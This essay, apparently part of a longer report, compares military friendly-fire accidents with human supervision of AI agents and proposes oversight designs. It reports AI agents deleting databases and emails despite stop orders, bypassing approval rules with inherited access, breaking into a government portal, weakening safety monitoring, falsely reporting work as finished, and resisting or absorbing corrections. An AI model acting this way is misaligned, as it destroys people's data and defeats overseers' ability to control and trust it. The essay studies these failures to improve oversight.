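A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the reverse, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure and so protects the system and its makers. Her examples included Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where pilots had to take over suddenly when ice led the autopilot to switch off. A person in this position is answerable but lacks much of the information, time, competence or power that the other four conditions for meaningful human control require.

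Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153-page report of the American inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown, and none to RCA. He suggests this is because military officers usually staff such boards and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. After the McCain collision, the Navy punished the ship's officers but nobody who had bought or built the steering system.

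Drivers can end up in the same position when they use Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car but requires them to keep watching. According to Kahn and colleagues, American regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a part, and judged that the design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. If the misuse was foreseeable, the drivers' inattention cannot be the whole explanation. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts.

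Blame does not always fall on the operator. After the Patriot shootdowns, Central Command overrode a recommendation to reprimand the tactical director and disciplined nobody. This spared people who had little control, but it also left nobody accountable. Limited control also does not excuse everything a person does. According to Iran, the operator who shot down flight 752 fired without the permission he needed. Elish's idea is a reason to ask how much control someone had before deciding how much to blame them.

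### Hindsight and selection

All of these explanations start from accidents, which distorts the evidence in two ways. The first is hindsight. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told different groups different endings. People tended to think the ending they had heard had been likely all along. An investigator who knows that flight 655 was an airliner will find it hard not to see the climb as obvious.

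The other problem is selection. Suppose 80 of 100 ships have faulty equipment that crews fail to mention at the change of watch, and over ten years five ships shoot at a friendly aircraft, four of them with these unreported faults. An investigator who reads only the accident reports finds the faults in 80% of cases and calls them the main cause. But the accident rate is 5% both among ships with the faults (4 in 80) and among the rest (1 in 20), so in this example the faults made no difference.

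Accident reports also leave out automation's successes, such as the missiles that Patriot crews intercepted in 2003, and the most dramatic accidents get the most attention.

The audit of Aegis, the Army's field tests of Patriot and the alerts about old target data all predate the deaths, so hindsight affects them less. They are still subject to selection bias, because auditors criticise many systems that never have a serious accident.

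### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

An early account can also get the cause wrong. On the morning of 2 March 2026, during an Iranian attack, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. The first official account, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* pointed out that this account did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or the air.

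By 5 March, the Wall Street Journal had reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets, according to EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles!* (2026). But Kuwait has Patriot batteries, which made the parallel with 2003 tempting. *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), written by an editor and published in New Lines Magazine that day, treated a Patriot missile as the consensus explanation and drew a warning about AI from it, but conceded that the cause might never be known. An apparently genuine video that appeared the next day shows a Kuwaiti jet close to a stricken F-15E.

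If the later reports are right, changing Patriot's software would not prevent a repeat. Pilot error may not be the final explanation either. A former F/A-18 pilot interviewed in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) could not see how anyone would make the same mistake three times at that range. He wondered whether a ground controller had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft, but found even that barely plausible. No official finding on the cause appears to be public. In December, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences.

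Visual identification of aircraft is not a reliable safeguard. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi gunships and shot them down, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, a former Army officer, studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He found that over three years the pilots, the helicopter units and the controllers had each drifted from the written procedures in ways that made sense for their own work, while assuming that the others still followed them, and he identified no single decisive error.

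Official vocabulary can also suggest a cause before an investigation has established one. On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, while the investigation was still under way, the Pentagon announced it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", as Toropin reports. The new term directs attention to the person or machine that chose the target, and away from the airspace plan, the IFF equipment and the training.

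### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun at the South African army's training ground at Lohatla swung out of position and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The gun could work under computer control, and some commentators suspected the software. A specialist at the defence publisher Jane's objected that it was "not a robot gone out of control", as Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) reports.

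The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the crews had set all eight guns to manual and clamped the barrels, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). One gun jammed, technicians repaired it, and it then swung to the left and fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. That time cannot be right, because it implies at least 7,200 rounds a minute from one barrel, and this type of gun fires about 550. At its normal rate, 15 to 20 shots take about two seconds. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives the same duration but counts only eight shells. An early press report described an officer trying to intervene while the gun emptied its magazines of 250 rounds, which would have taken nearly half a minute. On the minister's account, no supervisor could have understood what was happening in time to stop it.

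In January 2008 a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in the link between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign, and the army withdrew the guns from use in the meantime.

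The board and the police ruled out software and human negligence. Richard Young, who runs a defence technology company, disputed the finding on negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops, which keep it from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it starts to, were apparently not in place. An opposition politician later asked about similar safety pins and demanded the full report, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. If Young is right, somebody's decision before the exercise mattered more than anything a supervisor could have done during it, and a simple mechanical limit could have kept the gun from turning towards the other crews.

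## Do the lessons carry over to people who supervise AI agents?

Many of the people who supervise AI agents are software developers at a desk, and nothing they approve is likely to bring down an aircraft. The case for applying the military lessons to them is an argument from analogy:

1. The accidents happened because people watched passively, could not see the machine's state, had little time, and had grown used to output that was usually right.
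2. The work of supervising AI agents has the same four features.
3. No difference between the two kinds of work cancels the effect of those features.
4. Therefore people who supervise AI agents will probably fail in similar ways.

### What the accidents had in common

The Patriot shootdowns fit the first premise best, because all four features were present. Other cases fit only partly. The helmsman of USS John S. McCain was steering by hand, and the ship's steering system had raised so many alerts that the captain distrusted it. The crew of USS Vincennes had correct data but misread it. The target at Minab was a building that had stood in the same place for years.

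The premise is therefore too strong if it means that the four features always act together. The weaker claim that each feature contributed to several accidents still holds. The experiments on reliable machines and on long periods of watching support this claim for two of the features.

The premise also leaves out the organisation's role. The Army knew that Patriot misclassified tracks, and commanders bypassed alerts about old target data. A company that deploys AI agents could make the same kind of mistake however well its staff supervise them. Because the argument is based on accidents, it can at most indicate what kinds of failure to expect, not how often they will occur.

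### How developers supervise agents

The best evidence on the second premise comes from software development, where agents first came into wide use. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

These developers supervised agents mainly by setting limits and agreeing on a plan with the agent beforehand, then reviewing the result afterwards. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. To save time, they took shortcuts. Many treated the agreed plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof of correct code. One gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers to the same prompt. The Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile had also seemed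 to confirm each other, although two different agents probably share fewer faults than two identical radars.

The developers were not purely passive, since planning with an agent is more active than watching a radar screen. They also gave their agents small tasks, so it was reasonable to skip live monitoring. But developers who keep the same habits with longer tasks will have less basis for their confidence.

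A larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, shows where developers' checking is weakest. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) questioned developers in August and September 2026 and kept 203 of 583 responses after removing incomplete, hasty and suspicious ones. They asked separately about the code an agent writes and the actions it takes along the way. The distinction matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

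Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards.

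Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents reported reviewing agents' actions less carefully. Of this group, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported being less careful than the others with six of the seven kinds of action.

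The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports, and quickly approving a harmless action is not a mistake. Still, one result suggests that inspecting diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, helps. Developers who did so were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without careful review, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands.

### What the laboratories' figures show

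Anthropic has published usage data for Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

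In the terms used for weapons, these users moved from being in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic reads the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but users may also interrupt more because an agent that runs without approvals has more chances to go visibly wrong before it stops. The figures also don't show how often people failed to interrupt when they should have.

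By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's approval requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9% of requests.

Finding out whether people check an agent's requests requires planting a dangerous one, as Anthropic did in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. It didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous. The testers had the evidence in front of them, like the adviser on Vincennes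 whose readout showed the airliner climbing.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. This looks like the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

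Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review was weak. The testers worked in a practice environment and had no files of their own to lose. Real developers might do better, but even if they caught three times as many such commands, they would still miss about 59% of them.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans must reflect users' preferences rather than safety concerns. Still, people seem to engage more when deciding what the agent should do than when approving its commands one at a time.

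### Hidden settings and nine seconds

The argument's other two features, hidden machine state and speed, appear in incident records. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents in which something went wrong between people and AI systems with varying degrees of autonomy.

In one case, a coding agent on a routine task used an access token that the company PocketOS held for managing web domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete live data, and it deleted the company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Like the sailors on the McCain when the throttles were split, the people in charge misunderstood how their system was configured, and they had even less time to discover the mistake.

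In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a fault. That access let Kiro bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The McCain's captain had unknowingly removed a similar safeguard when he changed the steering mode.

The second premise therefore holds fairly well for software developers but has much less support in other fields. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent activity in Anthropic's February data, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

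### Differences that help the supervisor

Unlike most missile launches, many of an agent's actions can be reversed. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message), 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did with the results of those calls.

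Even when irreversible actions are rare, a long task can have a high chance of including one. If an agent takes 100 actions and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one is irreversible is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Real actions are not independent. An agent that emails customers takes many irreversible actions, while one that edits a draft takes few, so the risk is concentrated in certain tasks, and the supervisor has to know which. Wang and colleagues report that a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a single project's temporary files, and it deleted an entire section of the disk with a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

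Waiting also carries less risk. If a developer goes to lunch and leaves an approval request unanswered, the agent loses an hour of work. The captain of Vincennes believed that he might lose his ship if he waited. Developers therefore lack the best excuse for a hurried decision, but the volume of work can still rush them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. The reviewers of target lists before the Iran campaign had the same problem, and in both cases people had chosen how fast the work arrived.

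Computers can also record everything an agent does, whereas none of the data recorders in one Patriot battalion were working when it shot down the F/A-18. But only 20% of the surveyed developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, and a log can help a supervisor stop a harmful action only if someone reads it in time.

An incident in Australia shows the delay. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Officials said the agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI discovered the break-in in mid-August while reviewing past activity, about two months too late for anyone to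 intervene. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

Finally, an agent can stop and ask for clarification. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may not ask at the right moments. A supervisor who comes to rely on the questions may assume that nothing is wrong when the agent doesn't ask, as some of Maven's users apparently did.

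### Differences that make the work harder

A switch on a weapons console has a fixed effect in each mode, but an instruction in ordinary language can mean several things. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, the most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby and found that it had bought a dozen for about $31.

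An agent can still take an action that its instructions forbid. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions, so the prohibition does not work as a barrier. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

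People are less involved in long, complex tasks, which are the hardest to get right, because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In Anthropic's February data, 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% of those in highly complex tasks.

Supervising several agents adds to the workload. If one person runs ten agents and each sends an approval request every five minutes, that person gets 120 requests an hour and has at most an average of 30 seconds for each. In the survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

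An agent's account of its own work may also be false. Among the surveyed developers, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, while sounding very confident. A faulty radar can show a track that does not exist, but it does not also produce a fluent explanation of why the track is real. Supervisors who rely on an agent's summary to check its work have no independent evidence that the work is correct.

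### Failures with no close counterpart in older weapons

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, lists six ways in which people could lose control of military AI agents and argues that four have no counterpart in traditional automation. The last column of the table adds the most similar event from the accidents.

| Failure | What happens | Older counterpart, according to Sahoo | Nearest event in the accidents |
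|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an order to mean something the operator did not intend | None | An order to ready the Patriot launchers led to a launch |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | None | None |
| Belief resistance | The agent holds to its own assessment against the operator's | None | None |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small permitted actions add up to something nobody can undo | Limited | None close |
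| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent falls behind its real state | Partial | The McCain's crew did not know which station was steering |
| Cascade severance | One agent's odd behaviour makes others defensive and harder to correct | None | Two Patriot units strengthened each other's belief in a false missile |

Sahoo compares AI agents with older machines, leaving out the people who operated them. If those people count as part of the system, misread orders and spreading errors are old problems. It is harder to find precedents for correction absorption and belief resistance, because no Patriot battery kept pursuing a target on the grounds that its evidence was better than the officer's.

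Sahoo's paper includes an invented scenario to show how an agent might absorb a correction, acknowledging it without fully complying. Eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data. The commander tells them to ignore the false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. Sahoo measures the correction's effect as the actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change, which here is 0.4.

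This would be a new problem for the supervisor. The launcher operator near Tehran had no receipt showing whether his message had arrived, whereas the drone commander has a misleading one. But the scenario is not evidence that deployed military agents behave this way, and Sahoo offers no field data on how common any of the six failures is.

Wang and colleagues study real incidents and find more continuity. They sort the failures into 12 types, such as limited visibility, insufficient control and undetected errors. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the system worked largely by itself. More autonomy mostly changed the form of a failure, turning a wrong answer into a completed action. Of the 60 incidents in which people could see a problem but had no time to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy. Publicly reported incidents are not a fair sample, so these counts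 do not show how often each failure happens.

Stopping an agent can also be harder than it looks. A director at Meta who works on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, watched an agent built with OpenClaw software start to delete her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. She had the information, competence and authority to act, but she could not halt the agent through the channel she used to instruct it.

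According to Wang and colleagues, approval requests can also fail because the agent skips the request, the developers left it out for the one action that matters, or a person approves by habit. In the Kiro case, the agent inherited the authority of the person the rule was supposed to check. Patriot crews were familiar with approval by habit, but less so with a system that borrows its supervisor's authority.

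### Teams of agents and a ship's crew

Developers increasingly have agents work in teams, where each agent may leave a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The researchers made these goals incompatible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program sent the other 73 home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

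With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So how a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

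The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to discover the harm, and to try to fix it once they had discovered it. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the difference shrank to about four points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. On the news task, the behaviours explained part of the gap for only one model.

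The pattern resembles what happened on USS Gettysburg, where the new watch did not know about faults that had existed for weeks. In each case, no single job covered a problem with the whole system. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably solve this for the agents, just as working in pairs did not help the students in the cockpit experiments. Giving one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole program helped more, especially together with a written safety specification. On Gettysburg, though, an officer already had the authority to order a ceasefire and was slow to use it.

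The causes are probably different. Sailors get tired, fear for their lives and hesitate to contradict a superior. An agent may stay within its assigned task because its developer trained it to follow instructions closely. Nine copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots that nine sailors would not. The experiment compares the team with a single agent that could do the whole sepsis task, but no single sailor could run a cruiser. The study used only Anthropic's models, and its tasks forced a conflict between goals that many real projects avoid.

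A human supervisor sees even less of the work when agents operate as a team. Eight coding agents may each truthfully report that their part is finished when nobody has checked whether the whole program is safe.

### Which lessons carry over

The lesson that carries over best is that a person's approval adds little if they do not examine the evidence. Anthropic tested this directly with planted commands, on people using a current agent, and the result was worse than in most of the older experiments. The McCain's lesson about hidden settings also carries over, with an agent's permissions in place of the ship's steering modes. As at Minab, an organisation that supervises agents can use up its reviewers' time by choosing a faster pace.

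The lessons about decisions that can't wait apply less to most civilian agents. A company can usually make its agent wait, so it has less reason to accept a rushed review. It can also often undo an agent's changes if it kept a backup the agent couldn't access.

Hawley's advice to teach crews how their machine goes wrong may transfer less well than it seems. A Patriot crew could learn the system's typical errors and expect them to persist until the next upgrade. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that keeps a memory of earlier work can change from one week to the next without a declared update. What a supervisor learned about its errors last month could therefore be out of date.

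Experiments have not yet shown how well one person can supervise many agents over long tasks, whether agents absorb corrections in practice, or how people outside software development behave when supervising them. The military needs such experiments most urgently. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and argue that such agents weaken an operator's understanding and leave less time to intervene. They did not assess whether officers can supervise the agents, because that would take experiments with people. A first experiment could copy Anthropic's design by planting a faulty option among sound ones and counting how many officers reject it.

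## How should human oversight of AI agents be arranged?

About six in seven testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command that the company had planted. An organisation could respond by having people review each consequential action more carefully, or by relying less on reviews and more on limits, set in advance, on where, when and for how long a system may act, and on what. Lawyers, campaigners and soldiers have debated the same choice for autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

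### The case for approving each action

Human Rights Watch wants a person to decide each use of lethal force against people, partly to protect human dignity. It told the UN that a weapon that uses sensor data to pick out people reduces them to data points (Human Rights Watch, 2024). This objection would hold even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

The legal argument is that the facts may change after someone switches on an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that this person does not choose the particular target and may not know when or where the weapon will strike. By then, an enemy soldier may have surrendered, or civilians may have taken shelter in a building that troops have left. The user therefore has to judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole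 area and for as long as it is active. A commander might manage this for a system that fires only at incoming missiles over an empty stretch of sea for an hour, but nobody could for a weapon that searches a town for armed men for a week.

The Red Cross asks for bans on some autonomous weapons and strict limits on the rest, not for a person to approve every shot. Its argument supports last-moment approval mainly where the facts behind a decision can change after someone has set the limits. Similarly, if a manager lets an office agent send payment reminders all week, it may write on Thursday to a customer who died on Tuesday.

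### The case for control earlier on

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) argued that the debate about meaningful human control ignores how armed forces work. In an earlier version on the ICRC's law blog, Ekelhof described an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot receives the coordinates, a description of the target and an estimate of the harm to civilians. A computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bombs, and the pilot presses the switch without ever seeing the compound.

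By the time a pilot makes a decision about a target, intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already examined it. The pilot's decision adds little, but the organisation as a whole may still be in control. Drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, Ekelhof concludes that control is spread over many people and stages. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?* extends the question of who is in control to a weapon's developers and the planner who allowed the weapon into the area.

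Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, argued that last-moment overrides are least reliable when the stakes are highest. He imagines soldiers who have heard of a threat involving a white van, then see one and can judge it by how it moves and what is near it. Santoro argues that engineers can build such cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier, and that a soldier under stress cannot rely on them if they are not. Any rule will miss some real threats and hit some harmless vans. Santoro thinks commanders should decide beforehand how to balance these errors, while operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

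In C4ISRNET, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, calls a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure", because attention fades and skills decay. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often halted with an unclear error message, and the operator had to press P to proceed. Operators did this dozens of times a day or more, so pressing it no longer meant they had checked anything. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal, and one operator restarted the machine several times while it overdosed a patient.

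### How the two sides answer each other

Santoro's argument holds only if the operator knows no more than the machine, as he says himself. But operators sometimes know more. A soldier near the van may see children climb out of it, and the officers who dismissed the false attack warning in 1979 had direct lines to the satellites and radars. Santoro would instead have operators watch for a general decline in the machine's reliability, which is also hard. In the heart-sound trial, few participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. An operator doing this job might also miss a single bad target, such as the school in Minab.

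Designers make mistakes too. The overly broad criteria that led a Patriot battery to shoot down the Tornado were themselves limits set in advance.

A defender of approval can reply to Ekelhof that when control is spread over many people, nobody may end up exercising it. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry. In the F-16 example, the pilot would have had no way to notice if a family had moved into the compound since the planners last looked.

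But a final approver who saw the same outdated label as everyone else would not have saved the school either. Human Rights Watch accepts much of this. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks for systems whose speed and scale stay within what their users can mentally handle, and warns against automating life-and-death decisions in practice while a person remains formally in charge. Neither side defends hurried approval, but they still disagree about whether a person must decide each attack on people even if well-chosen limits would lead to fewer deaths. Accident evidence cannot settle that disagreement, because the dignity argument does not depend on error rates.

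Most of an office agent's work raises no question of dignity, though rejecting a job applicant or stopping someone's benefits may do so. Where dignity is not at issue, an organisation can choose the form of oversight that prevents the most harm with the attention its staff can give. That favours setting limits on most actions and having a properly informed person decide on a few.

### Two ways to spend 50 minutes

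A hypothetical office agent takes 200 actions a day, such as filing documents, changing records and sending emails, and five of them are irreversible. A supervisor who reviewed every action for 15 seconds would spend 50 minutes a day. Reviewing only the five irreversible actions, for ten minutes each, would take the same time.

A supervisor who has fifteen seconds for each request can read it but rarely has time to open a contract or phone a colleague. With ten minutes for each, the supervisor can do both, and faces five interruptions instead of 200.

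The second scheme has gaps, however. It requires someone to sort the actions correctly, and some that look reversible are not. A supervisor can withdraw an outsider's access to a shared folder, but can't undo any copying that has already happened. Other actions are reversible only if someone notices them. A wrong price in a catalogue is easy to correct, but it may go unnoticed for months.

Harm can also build up from small steps. Suppose the agent has misread a policy and gives 60 customers a day a $15 discount. No single discount is worth a review, but together they cost $900 a day, or $18,000 in 20 working days.

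Sahoo proposes an irreversibility budget for this problem. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the system adds up the scores. When the total reaches a budget the commander set, the agent has to pause until a person renews its authority. With a score of 0.02 for each discount and a budget of 1, the agent would pause after 50 discounts. Sahoo would also have the agent present its planned actions and their expected total score, so a supervisor could see all 60 discounts before the agent gave the first one.

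One weakness is that somebody has to estimate the scores. Simply adding them up also ignores how actions combine. For example, opening a folder to outsiders and copying customer records into it may each score low, but together they cause a data leak.

The supervisor could instead shorten the five long reviews to eight minutes each and spend the ten minutes saved on a random 20 of the other 195 actions, at 30 seconds each. If ten of the 195 share a fault, the sample has about a 67% chance of including at least one of them. If only one action is faulty, the chance is about 10%. Sampling is therefore much better at finding repeated errors than single ones, but the supervisor still has to recognise the error.

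### Fewer requests and firmer limits

Therac-25 operators stopped reading messages because nearly all of them were trivial. A developer can avoid this by letting agents take routine actions without approval and requesting it only for serious ones. Each request should show what will change, what evidence supports it and which changes are irreversible. A request can also cover a whole plan instead of 40 separate commands, since Claude Code's users seem to think harder about plans than about single actions. However, nobody then reviews the routine actions, and people may still approve even five requests a day by habit if the requests are nearly always sound.

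Those unseen actions need limits. The access token that led to the loss of PocketOS's database should have covered only web domains, and it could have expired when the task was finished. Limits must also be enforced outside the agent's instructions, since an agent may violate a typed prohibition, as Replit's did. Physical end-stops on the gun at Lohatla would have been such a limit.

Richard and colleagues suggest a similar approach for military agents, borrowed from self-driving cars. Engineers specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as road types, speeds and weather, and test it against them. A military agent would get a defined role, and software would check its high-consequence actions against fixed rules before carrying them out. Richard and colleagues concede that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road, and an enemy will look for situations the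 description left out.

Limits work even when the supervisor is tired or absent, but they take effort to set up, stop some useful work and depend on someone foreseeing the danger. They can also fail, as they did when Kiro inherited an engineer's access and when an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

### What the supervisor can see

The McCain's screens showed which station controlled the steering, but in small text that nobody noticed in the emergency. An agent's supervisor needs to see at a glance which mode the agent is in, whose authority it is using and what it is about to do. The display might read "Using Maria's administrator account; can delete live customer data; next step in 40 seconds". The software that enforces the permissions should supply this information, because the agent may report its own state incorrectly.

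Richard and colleagues add that a display should separate what an agent observed from what it inferred. They describe a system that maintains a picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next. If it passes on observations and inferences mixed together, the relieving officer cannot tell which are which. They also reviewed the research and found that more transparent displays tend to improve awareness and performance, but some also increase workload, and the results vary by task.

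In Sahoo's scheme, the agent also sends a short summary of its state at fixed intervals. If the supervisor does not confirm a summary, the agent may take only reversible actions until someone does. This would limit the damage an agent could do while its supervisor was absent, but a hurried supervisor could confirm summaries as automatically as the Therac-25's operators pressed P.

A clear display does not help if the data are wrong, as they were for Minab. Software can show the age and source of each important fact, and hold any irreversible action that relies on an old or single-source fact until someone checks it independently. Before an agent pays a supplier whose bank details have changed, for example, someone could call the supplier on a number from an earlier contract rather than the one in the email announcing the change. Having a second agent read the same email would not be an independent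 check.

The best evidence for this measure is the quick dismissal of the 1979 false alarm. It can fail, as at Minab, where commanders bypassed the alerts about old data. A hold on one named record would be harder to dismiss without checking than a general warning, especially if the person who lifts it has to give a reason. Holds would still take time, and most old records will turn out to be correct.

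### Delay and a stop that works

A delay before an irreversible act gives people time to notice a mistake, and nobody at PocketOS had that time. The system might hide deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. Keeping the files takes little storage, but holding the emails would add more than three hours to a task that needs 20 of them, each answering the last. A delay also helps only if somebody checks during it or someone affected can complain.

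When an agent was deleting her inbox, the Meta director could not stop it through the channel she used to give it tasks. A better stop mechanism would cut off the agent's access to the email account without going through the agent. It also has to leave the affected systems in a safe state. If an agent is moving customer records from one database to another, stopping halfway may leave some records in both and others in neither, so engineers need to build and rehearse the stop.

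People must also be willing to use their power to stop an agent. On USS Gettysburg, the officer who could have ordered a ceasefire was slow to do so. On the Carl Vinson, a seaman received a commendation for reporting a lost tool. A company could promise not to penalize anyone who stops an agent in good faith, although some stops will be mistaken and waste work. The evidence comes from observing well-run ships, not from experiments, so it cannot show how much the promise contributes.

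### Practice and records

Supervisors rarely see a serious error from a good agent, so they get little practice at recognising one. Airport security services deal with a similar problem by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An organisation could plant harmless copies of dangerous requests among the real ones and tell the supervisor straight away whether they caught each one. If one in 1,000 real requests is faulty, planting 19 more raises the share from 0.1% to about 2%.

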